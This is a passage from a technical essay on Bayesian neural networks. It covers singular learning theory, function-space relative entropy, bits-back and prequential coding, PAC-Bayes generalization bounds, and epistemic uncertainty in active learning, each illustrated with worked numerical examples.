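Watanabe's own theorem, restated in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), is that the negative log evidence equals the loss of the best weights plus the terms above. Subtracting the average loss under the posterior gives the relative entropy, and the large loss terms cancel.

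In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2 and k is 1, so each weight contributes ½ ln n. The one-weight example fits this pattern because its posterior narrowed by a factor of ten, and ln 10 = ½ ln 100. In a singular model, λ is smaller than d/2.

A two-weight example shows where the saving comes from. The weights a and b have a uniform prior over the square from −1 to 1, and their true values are both zero. One model outputs a and b separately, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the other outputs only the product ab, with the same noise. The table compares the two models at n = 10,000, where ln n is 9.21 and ln ln n is 2.22. The last column is the negative logarithm of the exact fraction of the square in which K(w) is at most 1/n.

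| Model | λ | Multiplicity | λ ln n − (k − 1) ln ln n (nats) | Exact region (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b separately, both truly 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.21 | 8.76 |
| Product ab, truly 0.25 | ½ | 1 | 4.61 | 3.93 |
| Product ab, truly 0 | ½ | 2 | 2.39 | 2.60 |

When the model outputs the weights a and b separately, the data confine them to a small disk. When it outputs their product, a value of 0.25 confines them only to a narrow strip along a curve, because doubling a and halving b leaves the product unchanged. If the product is zero, either weight can take any value as long as the other is near zero, so the region is a cross along the two axes. The cross covers more than 7 percent of the square, while the disk covers less than 0.02 percent. The multiplicity of 2 comes from the point where the axes cross.

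The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard approximation to the evidence, includes a penalty of ½ ln n for every weight. For the product model, the total penalty would be 9.21 nats, nearly four times the correct amount. Watanabe explains in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) that the BIC fails for singular models because their posteriors do not approach any normal distribution. At the center of a cross, for example, the loss has zero curvature in every direction, and Gaussian approximations rely on that curvature. Treating the weights as independent also fails, because *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* notes that in singular models this approximation has a coefficient of ln n that differs from the correct one.

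The learning coefficient does not depend on units. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave its local version unchanged. But the coefficient does depend on the true distribution, as the two product models show, and for real data nobody knows that distribution. It also describes the limit of infinite data, and the formula does not indicate how much data is enough. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the original theory as inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite samples.

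### Learning coefficients of real networks

The theorem concerns the best possible weights, but training finds only some good ones. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) therefore applies the volume law to the neighborhood of a single trained weight vector. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of such a neighborhood at one chosen threshold, whereas the local learning coefficient measures how fast that probability falls as the threshold tightens.

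To estimate it, researchers draw random weight vectors from a narrow posterior around the trained weights and calculate

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the draws − loss of the trained weights)

where β sets how strongly the draws favor a low loss. A simple case shows why this works. In the one-weight example, moving a distance δ from the posterior's center raises M by 50δ². The average of δ² is the posterior variance of 0.01, so the average rise is 0.5, which is the right value of λ for one regular weight. A direction in which the loss never rises would add nothing.

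Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. They compared the estimates with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. The volume law predicts that the bits needed per weight grow in proportion to λ/d, because a smaller region of good weights needs a finer grid. Models with a larger estimated λ did need more bits. The relation was nearly linear over a long stretch of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 once they excluded the points beyond that stretch.

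This is encouraging, but the R² is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise steadily during training and would have correlated somewhat anyway. Urdshals and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large language models. Exact values exist for simpler networks, and *From Global to Local* (2025) uses them to benchmark samplers, but calculating them becomes the bottleneck as the networks grow.

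A more basic problem is that the standard sampler can leave the region it is supposed to measure. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined the billion-weight model Pythia-1B at all 154 published training checkpoints. They divided it into 144 components and measured each one while the model completed sequences of nested brackets. They found that the sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions. Holding the draws closer to the trained weights doesn't help, because the estimate then reflects only the prior.

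Ji and colleagues instead accepted only draws that kept the predictions almost unchanged. The loss in that region is very nearly quadratic, so they could calculate the estimate from its curvatures. Each direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

where r is the width of the prior around the trained weights and τ plays the part of the number of observations. A direction counts for almost ½ if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²), and for almost nothing if it is well below. If a network had a clear division between weights that matter and weights that don't, the total would level off as τ increased, and that level would be λ. It never did. Between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, the total grew roughly in proportion to (τr²)^0.6, or about fifteenfold, because the curvatures range continuously from large to small.

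An estimate of λ for a large network therefore depends on the resolution of the measurement. The rule that information grows as λ ln n, with a fixed λ, may hold only with far more data than anyone has. In the range that Ji and colleagues examined, the information would grow much faster than the logarithm of the amount of data.

The estimates can still be useful for comparisons at a fixed resolution. Ji and colleagues ranked the final model's components by estimated λ and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The two rankings agreed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. They studied only one model and one artificial task, so the continuous range of curvatures needs checking in other models and tasks.

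### Entropy over functions

The weight vectors that cause this problem all compute the same function, so we could measure the distribution over functions instead. Each weight vector determines a function, so any distribution over weights also defines a distribution over functions.

These distributions over functions have no differential entropy. A space of functions has infinitely many dimensions and no equivalent of ordinary volume, so there are no densities to average (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024, *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*). Relative entropy does not require a volume. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows how to define it by calculating the relative entropy between the two joint distributions of outputs at a finite set of inputs, then taking the supremum over all such sets.

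Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that if two distributions use the same network, their relative entropy over functions is never larger than their relative entropy over weights. This is because converting weights into functions can only discard differences between the distributions. The relative entropy over functions is therefore finite whenever the relative entropy over weights is, as *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

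For the exact posterior, relative entropy to the prior is the same over weights as over functions. This is because the posterior density divided by the prior density is p(D | w) / p(D), which depends on the weights only through the function they compute. Relative entropy over weights is therefore the right measure in this case, despite the symmetries. The two values can differ for an approximate posterior. An approximation that covers a single peak of the 10-unit network's posterior has an extra 22.04 nats over weights but none over functions, because every peak contains the same functions.

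The relative entropy can be infinite when the prior doesn't come from the same network. People often have prior opinions about functions, for example that temperature changes smoothly over the day. A Gaussian process can express this. It is a distribution over functions whose outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Burt and colleagues prove that the relative entropy between a network's distribution and a Gaussian process is infinite in both directions, except for degenerate processes, which have only finitely many degrees of freedom.

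The one-weight model shows why. It outputs w for every input, so its outputs at any two inputs are equal. On a graph of one output against the other, all its probability lies on the diagonal. A Gaussian process that lets the two outputs vary separately spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives the diagonal a probability of zero. Relative entropy is infinite whenever one distribution gives positive probability to a set of outcomes that has zero probability under the other. For a network with d weights, the proof uses d + 1 inputs. The possible outputs form a surface of at most d dimensions in a space of d + 1, and the surface has no volume.

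Networks of different sizes have the same problem. With a single input, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10 units computes a line with 10 bends, while one with 11 units computes a line with 11. Burt and colleagues prove that, as long as each network has a density over its weights, counting bends perfectly separates the two distributions over functions, so their relative entropy is infinite. But the extra bend may be too slight to see. They point out that models with finitely many weights can approximate Gaussian processes very well in practice, so predictions can be similar even when the relative entropy is infinite.

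One response is to use only some of the inputs. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* replaces the supremum over all sets of inputs with an average over randomly chosen sets, and this average can be finite. Burt and colleagues tested this on linear regression problems, where they could calculate the exact posterior. The approximate methods tended to overfit, as expected, because using a limited set of inputs underestimates the distance from the prior.

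Cinquin and Bamler change the definition instead. They approximate the network as linear in its weights, which makes its distribution over functions Gaussian, and in effect add a little independent noise to both of the distributions being compared. The resulting regularized relative entropy is always finite. If the ordinary relative entropy is also finite, the regularized value approaches it as the noise shrinks; otherwise, the regularized value depends on how much noise is added. For example, suppose we compare the one-weight model, whose two outputs are always equal, with a Gaussian process that makes the two outputs independent, each with variance 1. With added noise of variance 0.01, the difference between the outputs contributes 1.81 nats to the relative entropy. With a variance of one millionth it contributes 6.41 nats, and each further hundredfold reduction in the variance adds 2.30.

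## What does the distance from prior to posterior measure?

With a proper prior, the relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior is a definite number of nats that measures how much the data changed the distribution of the weights. It also gives the length of a coded message and appears in guarantees about how well a network will do on new data.

### Information learned

Suppose the data have no noise, so each training example rules out every weight vector that gets it wrong. If the remaining vectors had a total prior probability of Z, their posterior density is 1/Z times their prior density, and the relative entropy is −ln Z. If Z is one millionth, the relative entropy is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Grant, Nestler and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing*, start from this shrinking set of networks and describe the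 relative entropy as the amount of information gained. When the data are noisy, each example doesn't rule weight vectors out but multiplies the density of each one by a factor that falls exponentially with its error.

For a particular data set, the drop in entropy can differ from the relative entropy. Suppose a weight is either A, with prior probability 0.9, or B, with probability 0.1, and we see data that are nine times as probable under B. The posterior is 50/50. The entropy has risen from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, although we have learned something. The relative entropy from prior to posterior is 0.511 nats.

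The two measures agree on average. Imagine drawing a weight vector from the prior, generating a data set D from it, and repeating this many times. The relative entropy averaged over those data sets is

average of ∫ p(w | D) ln p(w | D) dw − average of ∫ p(w | D) ln p(w) dw

The first term is minus the average entropy of the posterior. In the second term, ln p(w) does not depend on D, so we can average the posteriors first, and the average of all the posteriors is the prior. With its minus sign, the second term is therefore the entropy of the prior. This gives

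average KL(posterior ‖ prior) = h(prior) − average h(posterior) = I(w; D)

where I(w; D) is the mutual information between the weights and the data.

In the one-weight example, the relative entropy was 1.808 + m²/2 nats, where m is the sum of the 99 observations divided by 100. The sum has variance 99² from the uncertain weight plus 99 from the noise, or 9,900, so m has variance 0.99. The average relative entropy is therefore 1.808 + 0.495 = 2.303 nats, which exactly equals the drop in entropy. We can calculate this average before seeing any data, so we can use it to decide what data to collect.

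Grant and colleagues state that the relative entropy grows steadily with the number of examples, which is true on average but not for every data set. If the first observation in the one-weight model is 6, the posterior mean is 3 and the relative entropy is 4.60 nats. If the second is 0, the mean drops to 2 and the relative entropy to 2.22 nats, because the data now agree better with the prior.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the information that the data provide about the weights equals the information that the weights provide about the data, which can't exceed the entropy of the data. For example, the MNIST training set has 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Given the images, the entropy of their labels is at most 60,000 × ln 10, or about 138,000 nats. Even for a classifier with a billion weights, the exact posterior is therefore on average no more than 138,000 nats from the prior.

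These averages are over data sets that the prior predicts, and real data may be quite different. If the true weight in our example is always 3, the entropy still falls by 2.303 nats, but the relative entropy averages 6.22 nats. The other 3.92 nats measure how poorly the prior matched the true weight.

### Getting bits back

Relative entropy is also the cost of transmitting a noisy weight. A sender has the training inputs and their targets, while a receiver has only the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the targets in as few bits as possible. The two have agreed on a network, a prior p, a learning algorithm and a fine grid of width t for each weight. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the following scheme to work by Wallace in 1990. Hinton and van Camp developed it for neural networks and gave it the name "bits back". For a single weight,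 it works like this:

1. The sender trains on the full data set and obtains a distribution q over the weight.
2. The sender takes a string of random bits, which can be another message in coded form, and uses it to pick one exact value w from q. This uses up −ln t − ln q(w) nats of the string.
3. The sender transmits w with a code designed for the prior, at a cost of −ln t − ln p(w) nats.
4. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with this weight, at a cost of −ln p(D | w) nats.
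5. The receiver corrects the network's outputs with these errors and now has all the targets. Running the same learning algorithm produces the same q, and from q and w the receiver can work out the random bits that the sender used.

Because the receiver has recovered the random bits, they don't count toward the weight's net code length. Subtracting them cancels the grid width and leaves ln [q(w) / p(w)]. The average of this under q is KL(q ‖ p).

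In the one-weight example with m = 1 and a grid of width 0.001, sending a weight drawn from the posterior takes 8.33 nats on average. The posterior's entropy on that grid, 6.02 nats, is recovered, which leaves a net length of 2.31 nats.

The total description length of the targets is the expected misfit plus the relative entropy:

L(q) = average of −ln p(D | w) under q + KL(q ‖ p)

(For continuous targets there is also a constant that depends on how finely we record them.) L has the same form as the quantity that Achille and colleagues minimize, with β = 1, so a weight that hardly affects the outputs can be very noisy and take almost no bits to send. Weight decay doesn't save these bits because it corresponds to sending every weight with the same precision, which Hinton and van Camp call "a terrible waste of bits".

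### The evidence lower bound

The description length is closely related to the evidence. Writing out both of its terms as one integral gives

L(q) = ∫ q(w) ln [q(w) / (p(D | w) p(w))] dw

By Bayes' rule, p(D | w) p(w) equals p(w | D) p(D). Substituting this and taking out the constant p(D) gives

L(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − ln p(D)

The relative entropy here is between q and the posterior, not the prior. It is never negative, so L(q) is at least −ln p(D), with equality only if q is the exact posterior. This makes −L(q) a lower bound on the log evidence, called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions, such as independent Gaussians, for the q with the highest ELBO. This is practical because the ELBO can be calculated without knowing the posterior or the evidence, and maximizing it brings q as close to the posterior as the family allows.

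We can also arrange the terms to bring out the entropy of q:

L(q) = average of M(w) under q − h(q) + constant

where M is the quantity that training with weight decay minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes M alone. Variational inference minimizes the average of M minus the entropy, so it rewards a distribution for being wide.

In the one-weight example, if q is a Gaussian centered on m with standard deviation s, its width raises the average of M by 50s², while its entropy is ln s plus a constant. The best s minimizes 50s² − ln s, which gives s = 0.1, the width of the true posterior. Without the entropy term, s would shrink to zero. A q twice as wide as the posterior makes the message 0.81 nats longer than necessary, one half as wide makes it 0.32 nats longer, and one concentrated on a single point makes it infinitely long.

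### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a task with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, each described by 128 numbers. The training set had 105 molecules and the test set 420. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights, almost five for every training example. Their prior was a mixture of five Gaussians, whose positions and widths they adjusted during training.

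Relative error is the squared error on the test set divided by the error from always guessing the mean. The network with the lowest loss among five runs had a relative error of 0.286. The same network trained without noise or any penalty on its weights had one of 0.967, hardly better than guessing the mean.

The improvement over simpler methods was much smaller. Weight decay reached 0.317, with its penalty strength chosen on part of the training data. Linear regression with a penalty reached 0.291, but it had an unfair advantage because Hinton and van Camp chose its penalty using the test data. The comparison used a single small data set, and they call the results preliminary.

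A more serious problem was that when they counted the full description length of the weights from the beginning, training quickly made all the weights equal except the output bias, which it set to predict the mean. To avoid this, they started by counting 5 percent of that length and gradually raised the share to 100 percent. But the useless solution, with a relative error of about 1.0, had the shortest total description of all. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle of minimum description length or for their way of describing the weights.

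Their coding scheme probably caused much of the problem. They did not count the bits needed to send the adjusted prior, so hundreds of identical weights could take very few bits to encode under a prior concentrated on one value. They also treated the weights as independent, which can overstate the description length of a good network. Whatever the cause, the good result came from a local minimum that they reached by temporarily reducing the penalty on the weights' description length, so it doesn't show that the shortest description predicts best.

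### Codes that never send the weights

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared this variational code with prequential coding, another way to send the labels of a data set. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits the first few labels with a code that treats all classes as equally likely. Both train the network on those labels, use its predicted probabilities to code the next block, and train again on all the labels so far, repeating this until every label has been sent. The sender doesn't transmit the weights, because the receiver can reproduce them.

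An exact Bayesian would get the same code length either way. The probability of all the labels is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

ln p(D) = ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In practice, the code lengths were very different. The table gives the best code of each type for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels, and the test accuracy of the network that produced it.

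| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally likely | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational code was more than five times as long on MNIST and about twice as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training explicitly minimizes its length.

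The variational code is longer than the exact Bayesian code by KL(q ‖ posterior). If the exact code for MNIST were as short as the prequential one, this distance would be about 18 kilobits, or 12,500 nats. q may cover only one of the posterior's symmetric copies, but that can't explain much of the distance, since the symmetries of a layer of 128 tanh units account for only 585 nats.

Blier and Ollivier suggest several other causes. The optimizer may not have found the best q. The family they used, Gaussians with independent weights, may contain nothing close to the posterior. The exact Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the prior was responsible, because Gaussian priors with other variances gave similar results.

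The independence assumption seems the most likely cause of the longer variational code, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Blier and Ollivier used a different network for each code, selecting the best one for each. The prequential networks also benefited from ordinary training methods such as dropout and early stopping. The CIFAR-10 accuracies suggest that much of the extra length came from poor predictions rather than information in the weights. A long variational code therefore doesn't mean that the data contained a lot to learn.

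The variational code did give the right answer when there was nothing to learn. Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The relative entropy made up about half of the total length with the true labels. With random labels it fell to zero, and the total rose to that of the uniform code. Ordinary training can memorize random labels, but storing them in the weights takes at least as many bits as it saves.

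A better prior and a better family of distributions could shorten the variational code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal variational codes exist for transformer encoders, but finding them by training is a separate problem.

### Sending a random sample of the weights

In bits-back coding, the receiver can recover the random bits used to choose the weights only after it has the training targets, so the method can't be used just to shrink a network to fit on a phone. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) introduces a method called MIRACLE that avoids this problem. The sender and receiver use the same random number generator to draw the same list of about exp(KL(q ‖ p)) weight vectors from the prior p. The sender picks one at random, favoring those with a high ratio q(w)/p(w), and transmits only its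 position in the list, which takes about KL(q ‖ p) nats.

A list for the whole network would be impossibly long, so Havasi and colleagues divide the weights into small blocks. For LeNet-5, a small image classifier, they allotted 20 bits to each block, which corresponds to a list of about a million candidates. This compressed the network from 1,720 to 3.03 kilobytes, or about 0.06 bits per weight. Its test error on MNIST was 0.69 percent, compared with 0.7 percent before compression.

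The average message needed to send a random sample of a network's learned weights is at least as long as the mutual information between the data and the weights. It reaches this minimum when the prior equals the average of q over all data sets.

### Choosing between models

If q is the exact posterior, the formula for the description length gives

ln p(D) = average of ln p(D | w) under the posterior − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

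The log evidence is the average fit minus the relative entropy. A larger network usually fits better, but its posterior may have to lie further from its prior. Comparing models by their evidence therefore penalizes complexity without held-out data. A difference of one nat in log evidence multiplies the odds in favor of the better-scoring model by e, or about 2.72. Honkela and Valpola note that the differences are often so large that a single model dominates.

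One weakness of the evidence is that it depends heavily on parts of the prior that hardly affect predictions. Suppose the 99 observations add up to 100, and we replace the prior N(0, 1) with one whose standard deviation is 1,000. The posterior mean changes from 1 to 1.01, and the average fit is almost the same. But the relative entropy rises from 2.31 to 8.71 nats, so the evidence falls by a factor of about 600. Someone using the evidence to choose between the two models would strongly prefer the first, although both make almost identical predictions.

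For large networks, we usually have only the lower bound, the ELBO. Ranking models by ELBO penalizes each one by KL(q ‖ posterior), which may be much larger for some models than for others. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the variational code favored small networks with poor test accuracy.

Honkela and Valpola nevertheless consider the bound more practical than the exact evidence. They worry that the exact evidence may favor models with many symmetric copies of each solution when only one copy is used in practice. For ordinary symmetries, this worry seems mistaken. Restricting the prior to one copy of each solution would multiply its density there by the number of copies. This would leave the likelihood averaged over the prior unchanged, so the copies give a model no advantage and matter only when an approximation misses some of them.

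The evidence, even when computed exactly, adds up the log probabilities of all the observations in sequence, including early predictions from very little data. It therefore doesn't measure how well a fully trained model predicts. A large network may predict badly at first and become the best later. Blier and Ollivier saw this with an image classifier on CIFAR-10. After 1,000 examples, its predictions for new labels were already better than the uniform code, but the prequential code needed 5,000 to make up for the early losses. The evidence can have the same problem because it is a sum of the same form. If we only care about predictions after training, held-out data measure their quality more directly.

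### Guarantees for new data

Relative entropy can also limit how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. The relevant theory is called PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Choose a prior p before seeing the data, and a loss that always lies between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n independent training examples, every distribution q satisfies

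average test loss ≤ average training loss + √{ [KL(q ‖ p) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)] / (2n) }

Both averages are over weights drawn from q. This is a simplified and slightly looser form of the bound in Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*.

Suppose that the relative entropy is 5,000 nats, there are 55,000 training examples, and we want 95 percent confidence, so δ = 0.05. The logarithm is only 8.8 nats, and the gap is

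√(5,008.8 / 110,000) = 0.213

If the training error is 3 percent, the test error is therefore at most about 24 percent. The tighter version that Lamb and colleagues use lowers this to about 16 percent. For the simple formula to give a gap of 0.1, the relative entropy would have to fall to about 1,090 nats.

The bound holds even if the prior p is wrong or q is not the posterior. A bad prior only makes the bound weaker. But p must not depend on the training examples, and the bound applies to networks drawn at random from q, not to the averaged prediction of a Bayesian neural network. For a point estimate under a continuous prior, the relative entropy is infinite, so the bound gives no information.

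A bound is vacuous if it allows a loss no better than guessing. Bounds for neural networks had long been usually vacuous. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* computed nonvacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. "Stochastic" means that the weights are random, which keeps the relative entropy finite.

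### Bounds for large models

Most recent bounds for large language models use compression instead of a distribution over weights. If the weights can take only a finite number of values, we can choose a prior that gives a compressed file of L bits a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ. A point estimate then has a finite relative entropy to the prior of about L × ln 2 nats. The file size takes the place of the distance from prior to posterior, and the guarantee applies to a single network instead of networks drawn at random from a posterior.

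*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The models have far more weights than the training data has documents, so a useful bound that treats documents as the independent examples would require extreme compression. The paper instead bounds the average loss if each token were drawn again with the preceding text unchanged. This guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover entirely new documents.

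In a typical case, each weight takes 3 bits and there are 20 training tokens per weight. The bound on the gap between test and training loss is then about 1.8 nats per token. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the test loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8. This is far below the 10.8 nats from random guessing among 50,000 tokens, but almost twice the training loss. The bound gets tighter in larger models, partly because their loss varies less from token to token and partly because rounding their weights raises the loss less.

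A file that uses a fixed number of bits per weight grows with the network, even if the network learns nothing more. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by coding the training process. The student network generates candidate training texts, and a teacher network, trained on real data, selects which candidates the student learns from. The code records only these selections. As in MIRACLE, each selection takes about as many nats as the relative entropy between the two networks' predictions. The code adds up these relative entropies, as the teacher-student method described earlier does.

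This code takes about one bit per weight for models trained with the best balance of size and data, and less as the models grow. It gives the tightest bounds so far for language models with billions of weights. At a fixed loss, larger networks compressed to fewer total bits than smaller ones. These results suggest that inefficient codes are a large part of why bounds are vacuous, although *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) says that vacuous bounds are largely attributed to the immense number of weights.

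The guarantee applies to the student, not the original teacher. Producing the code would take far too long, because the search time grows exponentially with the relative entropy. Qiu and colleagues only calculate the code's length, which is enough for the bound and takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The tightest guarantees start from a network that is already trained. Lamb and colleagues studied language models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. They kept the original model fixed and trained only a small adjustment, so only the adjustment counts toward the bound's complexity term. In one version, for a model with 8 billion weights, they trained one number for each of the 32 layers and stored each number in two bits. A 16-bit scale shared by all the layers brings the total to 80 bits.

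Including the bits needed to state the file's length, the total is 91 bits, or 63 nats. With 55,000 examples, the gap in the simple formula would be only 0.026. The information in the original model adds nothing to the total because the model is part of the prior, but this is valid only if the model doesn't depend on the examples used for the bound. The guarantee also no longer holds if the kinds of prompts or responses change after the judge is deployed.

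One can still use a distribution over the weights if the adjustment is small. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a Gaussian prior for the adjustments to models with 7 to 70 billion weights and reports non-vacuous bounds per token.

Another approach replaces the prior with the distribution of trained weights over all possible data sets. The average relative entropy is then the mutual information between the weights and the data, as in the identity above, but with the results of training in place of the exact posterior. This mutual information can be infinite when training is deterministic and the weights are continuous. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, therefore use the simple estimate described earlier, the area between the loss curve and its final level, which they call the regret of the prequential code. They prove that the average regret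 is at least the mutual information between the weights and the labels, given the inputs. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as we could assign them if we knew the weights and how training produces them. This assumption fails when a network underfits or memorizes heavily, and it can't be checked directly.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their regret with how much worse they did on test data than on training data. The correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights, based on a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. But the comparison is biased toward the regret, which is itself a kind of generalization gap because it compares the losses on examples before and after training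 on them. We would expect it to correlate with the gap on test data even if it were a poor measure of the information in the weights.

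## Does weight entropy show what the network does not know?

The entropy of the weights is a single number for the whole network, so it is the same for every input. To decide whether to trust a prediction, we need to know how uncertain the prediction is for that particular input, and this requires working out how much of its uncertainty comes from not knowing the weights.

### Noise and ignorance

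A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy, like a coin toss, and even the right weights could not predict it with certainty. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction can also be uncertain because several sets of weights are plausible given the data, and they give different predictions. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training data can reduce it.

For a given input, the two add up to the entropy of the averaged prediction:

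H(averaged prediction) = average H(prediction with fixed weights) + I(y; w)

Both averages are over the posterior. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label y that would remain, on average, if we knew the weights. The second is the mutual information between y and the weights, which is how much we expect to learn about the weights from observing y.

For example, suppose two equally likely weight settings give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that a photo shows a cat. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each setting's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats. We can check this using the weights. Before we see the label, the entropy over the two settings is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Either label makes one setting nine times as probable as the other, which lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats, also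 a drop of 0.368 nats.

If both settings predict 0.5, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 0.693 nats. But we would learn nothing from the label about which setting is right, so the mutual information is zero. More data would therefore help only in the first case.

A point estimate makes only one prediction for each input, so the mutual information is zero everywhere, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. If it outputs a probability of 0.5, we can't tell whether the reason is noise or ignorance.

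### Choosing what to measure

Labels are often expensive, so active learning collects the most informative ones first. *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (MacKay, 1992) proposes choosing the input whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of the weights the most. For each candidate input, we update the posterior as if we had seen each possible label, then average the resulting entropies, weighted by the labels' current predicted probabilities. The current entropy minus this average is the expected reduction, which equals the mutual information between the label and the weights.

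In a model of a straight line through the origin, the output is w times x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the prior on w is N(0, 1). A measurement at x lowers the entropy of w by ½ ln(1 + x²), so the criterion always selects the available input farthest from zero. The reduction is 0.347 nats at x = 1 and 2.308 nats at x = 10, which means one measurement at 10 lowers the entropy as much as a hundred at 1.

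This is good advice if the relationship is a straight line. If it bends, a measurement at 10 may reveal little about what happens near 1. MacKay warned that the approach assumes the hypothesis space is correct and that this might be its main weakness.

### Measuring disagreement instead

For a neural network, the calculation is much harder. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) that the entropy of a posterior over many weights is usually intractable, and that estimates of it from samples tend to be biased. The method also needs a new posterior for every combination of candidate and label. Choosing a single image from 10,000 unlabeled ones, with ten possible classes, would require 100,000 posteriors.

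Their solution, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), calculates the same mutual information from the predictions. We draw weight vectors from the current posterior, calculate the entropy of their averaged prediction, and subtract the average entropy of their individual predictions. This requires only one posterior, and the entropies are over a few possible labels instead of a huge number of weights.

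BALD picks inputs for which the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual weight vectors give confident predictions. Picking the input with the most uncertain averaged prediction would be simpler, but that rule can't distinguish our two cat photos and may keep selecting inputs whose labels are pure noise.

BALD still needs a good posterior. Houlsby and colleagues tested this on classifiers built from Gaussian processes, using extensive random sampling as the reference. Replacing the posterior with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centered on the posterior's peak, caused an error of about 42 percent. Fitting the Gaussian with expectation propagation, a more accurate method, reduced the error to 7.5 percent.

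### A weight that training never tests

The total entropy of the weights and the uncertainty of a prediction can be very different. For example, the straight-line model could have a second input, so that its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, with independent N(0, 1) priors on both weights. In all 99 training examples, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, perhaps because the second input is a sensor that has never gone off.

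The data reduce the standard deviation of w₁ to 0.1, as in the one-weight example. They leave w₂ at its prior, with a standard deviation of 1 and an entropy of 1.419 nats. The uncertainty about w₂ makes no difference at the familiar input (1, 0), where the predictive variance is 1.01 and another label would provide only 0.005 nats about the weights.

If the sensor activates and the input becomes (1, 1), the variance rises to 2.01 and the mutual information to 0.349 nats. At (1, 10), the variance is 101.01 and the mutual information is 2.308 nats. Training with weight decay would set w₂ to zero, and the resulting point estimate would give all three inputs the same prediction and a variance of 1.

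The entropy of w₂ therefore did reflect something the network did not know, but we could see this only by checking the predictions for the right input. Some of the entropy of a network's weights, such as the 22 nats from the symmetries of ten hidden units, never affects any prediction. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *Looking at the posterior* that irrelevant weights can make the posterior broad, but add nothing to an input's epistemic uncertainty if learning that input's label would not narrow their distribution.

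The size of the warning also comes entirely from the prior. If the prior standard deviation of w₂ were 10 instead of 1, the mutual information at (1, 1) would be 2.308 nats instead of 0.349, and no training example could show which prior was better.

### Information that does not help prediction

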